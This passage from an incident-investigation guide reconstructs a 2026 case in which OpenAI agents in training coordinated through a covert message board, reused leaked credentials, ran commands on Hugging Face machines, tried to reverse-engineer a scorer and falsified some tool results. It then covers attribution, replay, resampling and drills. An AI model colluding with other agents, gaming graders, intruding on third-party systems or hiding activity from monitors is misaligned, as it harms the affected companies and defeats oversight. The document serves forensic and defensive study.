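The July records alone would suggest only that a faulty setting had let the agents find each other. Earlier records show that agents had been leaving notes during training for about two months, so OpenAI also had to change how it trains its models. METR couldn't investigate the earlier notes because the agreed period for its investigation began on 26 June and almost all its transcripts were from 7 July or later.

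A practical rule is to keep moving the start of the review period back until investigators reach sessions in which the agents had the same opportunity but didn't behave the same way. The end of the period needs similar care. For example, agents were still gaining access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

### Four partial records

No single investigator had a complete record of the attack.

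| Investigator | Main records | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own platform logs, and agents' logs from the outside machine | 9 to 13 July |
| OpenAI | Its system logs, the agents' transcripts, and files the agents had stored elsewhere | From 20 April |
| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning traces, and a copy of the message board | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
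| A security company, writing for SC Media | 510 of 544 files that agents had left in two public repositories | Under nine hours on 11 and 12 July |

The outside company's account, SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, shows how much a small part of the record can contain. The company's files covered about 8 percent of a 108-hour campaign, but they included tools, command output and stolen files, so it could partly reconstruct that period command by command. It couldn't have determined from those files how the campaign began.

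METR's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each session but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated those times and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times. A timeline that combines the accounts looks like this:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 16:01 | First write to the new message board | OpenAI |
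| 8 July, about 23:00 | First message there intended for other agents | METR |
| 9 July, 02:28 | Earliest attacker action that Hugging Face recovered | Schneier |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents first run code on the outside machine | OpenAI |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face machine first returns internal data | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent's command first runs on a Hugging Face machine | OpenAI |
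| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same time | METR |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered | Schneier |

For the events of 10 and 11 July, METR's estimated times are within a few minutes of OpenAI's. This is reassuring, although OpenAI supplied the data for both.

OpenAI dates the message board seven hours earlier than METR does. According to METR, the agent that started the board spent about seven hours testing whether it could create folders before it used a folder's name to ask for help. OpenAI's entry therefore probably refers to one of those tests. Investigators need the transcript to see when the agent began using folders as messages, because a system log records only that a folder appeared.

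The other gap is harder to explain. The earliest action Hugging Face recovered came six hours before OpenAI's agents first ran code on the outside machine. Hugging Face also counted submissions to that machine's testing service, so the early entries may be failed attempts. A wrong clock could also explain the gap. The timeline should keep both times and note that the cause of the gap is unknown.

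### Whose agents they were

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company had recorded more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was behind them. The logs could show in detail what the intruder did, but they didn't identify the operator.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating the alert from its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in someone else's account on an outside platform. It warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

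The credentials alone were fairly weak evidence, because some Hugging Face credentials had been in a public dataset where two unrelated intruders could have found them. But Hugging Face then reported that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account had also appeared in its investigation. The three matches together are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Companies can make such a comparison early by exchanging server names, account names and hashes of long random credentials, without sharing their full logs.

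OpenAI still had to determine which of its agents had done what. Many of them had used the same Artifactory credential, so it didn't show which agent had acted. The names the agents signed on their messages were also poor evidence of identity, because the agents had chosen them. METR instead searched the transcripts for the tool call that had written each message. It did this for 100 random messages and concluded that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity.

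OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, chosen because they contained signs of the intrusion. Investigators can use such a sample to learn how the attack worked, but not to estimate what share of agents joined in, because it leaves out agents that read the board and did nothing. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for the board's address. Many still had short gaps, partly because resets of the agents' machines had erased some of the activity.

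When linking actions to permissions, an investigator should record both what a credential technically allowed and what the operator meant it to allow. An "allowed" entry in a log is not enough to establish both. In May, for example, OpenAI's agents left notes using credentials that OpenAI had given them to install packages. The agents didn't exploit any flaw, because the system permitted the notes, although nobody had intended it to.

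### What the agents had read, and what they wanted

On the morning of 11 July, an agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face machine, and another posted a reproduction on the board. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack then rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. This order of events fits the explanation that the messages led agents to join, but doesn't prove it, because many of the agents were already looking for ways to cheat.

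Impossible exercises were probably part of the cause too. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the exercises discussed on the board. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the board. An agent with an impossible exercise has reason to keep working, so these figures can't separate the effect of the exercise from that of the extra time.

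Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions, and OpenAI describes their aim similarly, but METR argues that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents' actions alone don't show which explanation is right, because agents with either aim would download many of the same files.

METR's explanation is stronger. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves, so they had little need to steal them. They held back because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. Hugging Face drew its conclusion without access to the agents' reasoning, which METR had along with the messages. The messages are somewhat better evidence than private reasoning because other agents acted on them.

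Some caution is still necessary because METR had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the model tended to believe the agents under review. The analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check. In one early draft, an analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.

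### Effects and disagreements

To establish an incident's effects, investigators need evidence from both the company running the agents and the company whose systems they accessed. OpenAI reports that its agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently related to the exercises, and that it found no tampering with public models. Investigators need the command records to determine how far the agents got and the file records to determine which customers' files were involved.

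The accounts also differ on details. According to OpenAI, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while METR mentions two in describing the same discovery. Revoking all 14 is the safe course until somebody resolves the difference. METR also found that agents had falsified some recorded tool results, as small tests, in about 7 percent of the transcripts. OpenAI, however, reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see.

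With each statement marked, part of the findings might look like this:

| Statement | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's command ran on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 on 11 July | Recorded | OpenAI's event list, with a matching estimate from METR |
| OpenAI's agents were Hugging Face's intruders | Inferred, with little doubt | Matching credentials, server name and storage account |
| The agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer | Inferred, with some doubt | Their messages and reasoning |
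| Why so many agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July | Unknown | METR suspects an outside process ended them |
| Whether agents altered the message board before OpenAI copied it | Unknown, but unlikely | METR saw only failed attempts, but had no transcripts from 19 July, when agents had administrator access |

Marking something as "unknown" is more useful if the report also explains why it is unknown. OpenAI might still be able to explain the sudden stop from the logs of the software that schedules its agents. But if an agent did delete messages on 19 July, the copy made a day later won't contain them.

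### Why a second run doesn't reproduce the incident

Running the agents again in August wouldn't have settled these questions. A model's output varies from run to run, so a second group of agents would have taken different actions and written different messages, changing what the others did. OpenAI had also restricted access to the main model and removed Artifactory from the environment, while Hugging Face had closed the openings and replaced the credentials. At the example firm, the provider may have updated the model within a month, and somebody may have edited the documentation page or moved the password file.

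Replaying a session avoids these problems because it generates nothing new. Software steps through the stored record in order and returns the recorded result for each tool call, without contacting any outside system. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* is an interactive replay of 17,613 logged actions. The example firm could replay the coding task through its gateway to check whether a new rule would have blocked the request to open the password file, much as OpenAI replayed the July record through its new monitors. The replay can't show what the agent would have tried after being blocked, because no record of that exists.

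The firm can help answer that question by resampling, which means giving the model the exact input it had at one recorded point and letting it continue many times. The harness should record the next tool call each time without carrying it out.

Suppose the firm resamples the sub-agent 200 times from the moment after it read the database password. In 60 continuations, or 30 percent, the next tool call queries the customer database. The original query was therefore not a rare outcome, and other agents on the same model may well do the same. The firm then removes the documentation page from the input and resamples 200 more times. If the number of continuations that query the database falls to 4, the page was an important cause. If it falls only to 58, the page probably made little difference, although with samples this small the true effect could still be as large as about ten percentage points.

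Rerunning the model with a page removed from its input measures how the model tends to behave under those conditions, but it can't prove what caused the original query. Removing the page also shortens the input, which may itself affect the result. The test requires the original model version, settings and full input, including any reasoning text that the provider may have withheld.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on recorded tool results by showing them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The fresh copies were far more likely to recognise that the systems were real than the model had been during the incident. This suggests that the evidence was clear enough, and that something in the longer session, such as the claim that the exercise was a simulation, led the model to discount it. But part of the difference may be because the fresh copies were asked for a verdict on each result, while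 the original model was working on another task. A cleaner test would continue the session from a recorded point with and without the claim about the simulation.

In preliminary experiments using new runs, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and harness from its products. This is good evidence that the test setup contributed to the incident, but it doesn't show which part mattered, because OpenAI changed the instructions and the harness together.

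### Finding the agent and step responsible

With hundreds of agents involved, investigators would like software to identify the agent and the step where things went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using Who&When, a dataset of logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

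The researchers tried three ways of using a language model to find that step. The model could read the whole log at once, go through it one step at a time, or repeatedly decide which half of the log contained the mistake. Some methods did worse than random guessing. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, but the best method for finding the step was right only 14.2 percent of the time.

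*Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by having the model propose a correction and predict what would have followed. Accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose from 16.7 to 47.5 percent for software-designed systems, and from 12.1 to 29.3 percent for hand-built ones. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on failures produced partly by replaying sessions with a corrected step, and that model outperformed much larger commercial models of the time. Current models may do better. At 47.5 percent accuracy, the software would still be wrong more often than right, so its answer is mainly useful for suggesting where to start reading.

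The definition of the decisive step also needs changing for security work, because an agent can complete its task and still leak a password. The decisive step would instead be the earliest one that, if corrected, would have prevented the harm. In July there were many candidates, including the impossible exercises, the shared credential, the first message and the decision not to stop an evaluation after an alert on 27 June. Naming only one as the cause would leave the others unfixed.

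### One incident from two logs

Suppose the example firm discovers that the sub-agent in the coding task copied 48,000 of the 310,000 rows in the customer table. One investigator receives only the metadata, and another also receives the full transcripts.

| Question | Metadata only | Full transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the task? | engineer-214 | engineer-214 |
| How did the agent get the password? | It read the file at 09:14, and gateway rule 14 allowed this | The same |
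| What had the main agent asked it to do? | Open | Find where the test gets its settings |
| Did anything it read tell it to query the database? | Open | No. The documentation page held no such instruction |
| Which customers were affected? | Open | Those with invoices in February |
| Where did the agent put the rows? | Open | In a file on the same machine |
| Did another program copy that file? | Open | Open |
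| Why did the agent run the query? | Open | Its reasoning mentions checking real February dates, which is plausible but unproven |
| Would it do this again? | Open | Open |

The question about customers has the most immediate consequences. Unless the database kept the text of the query, the firm with only metadata can't tell which 48,000 customers' records the agent copied, so it may have to warn all 310,000.

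The host log may show whether another program opened the file, and resampling can estimate how likely the agent is to repeat the query. More transcript text wouldn't answer either question. The second investigator can use the metadata to go straight to the entries from 09:14 to 09:17, which saves a lot of reading. If a firm kept transcripts without searchable metadata, its investigators might take days to find the relevant entries.

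### A timed drill

The firm can test how well its logs support an investigation before an incident occurs. Someone outside the investigation team chooses a past session, takes as long as they need to work out what happened, and writes 12 questions about it, with answers. Two of the questions should be unanswerable from the logs. Two investigators who have never seen the session then examine it separately for two hours.

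They should start with only a time and a network address, as if an outside company had complained. Giving them the session identifier would skip one of the hardest parts of the July investigation. Each answer has to cite a log entry, and "unknown" counts as correct only if the logs really don't contain the answer. The results might look like this:

| Result | Investigator A | Investigator B |
|---|---|---|
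| Correct, with a log entry | 7 | 8 |
| Correctly marked unknown | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | 1 | 2 |
| No answer in two hours | 2 | 1 |

A wrong answer is worse than a missing one, because the firm may act on it. For each wrong or missing answer, the organiser should check whether the logs contained the right one. If they did, the investigators need better search tools or more practice. If they didn't, the firm should add a field to the logs or keep the text for longer. Giving another pair of investigators only the metadata would show how many answers depend on the text.

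The drill should also record how long each investigator took to name the credentials to revoke and the outside parties to warn, because both are more urgent than a complete account, which can wait a week.

Investigators should practise with the tools they would use in a real incident. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, and it advises others to have one tested and ready. A drill on a harmless session wouldn't reveal this problem, so at least one drill a year should use material from a real attack or a realistic rehearsal. Another should involve an agent that the firm rents, and should be timed from when the firm asks the vendor for the agent's logs.
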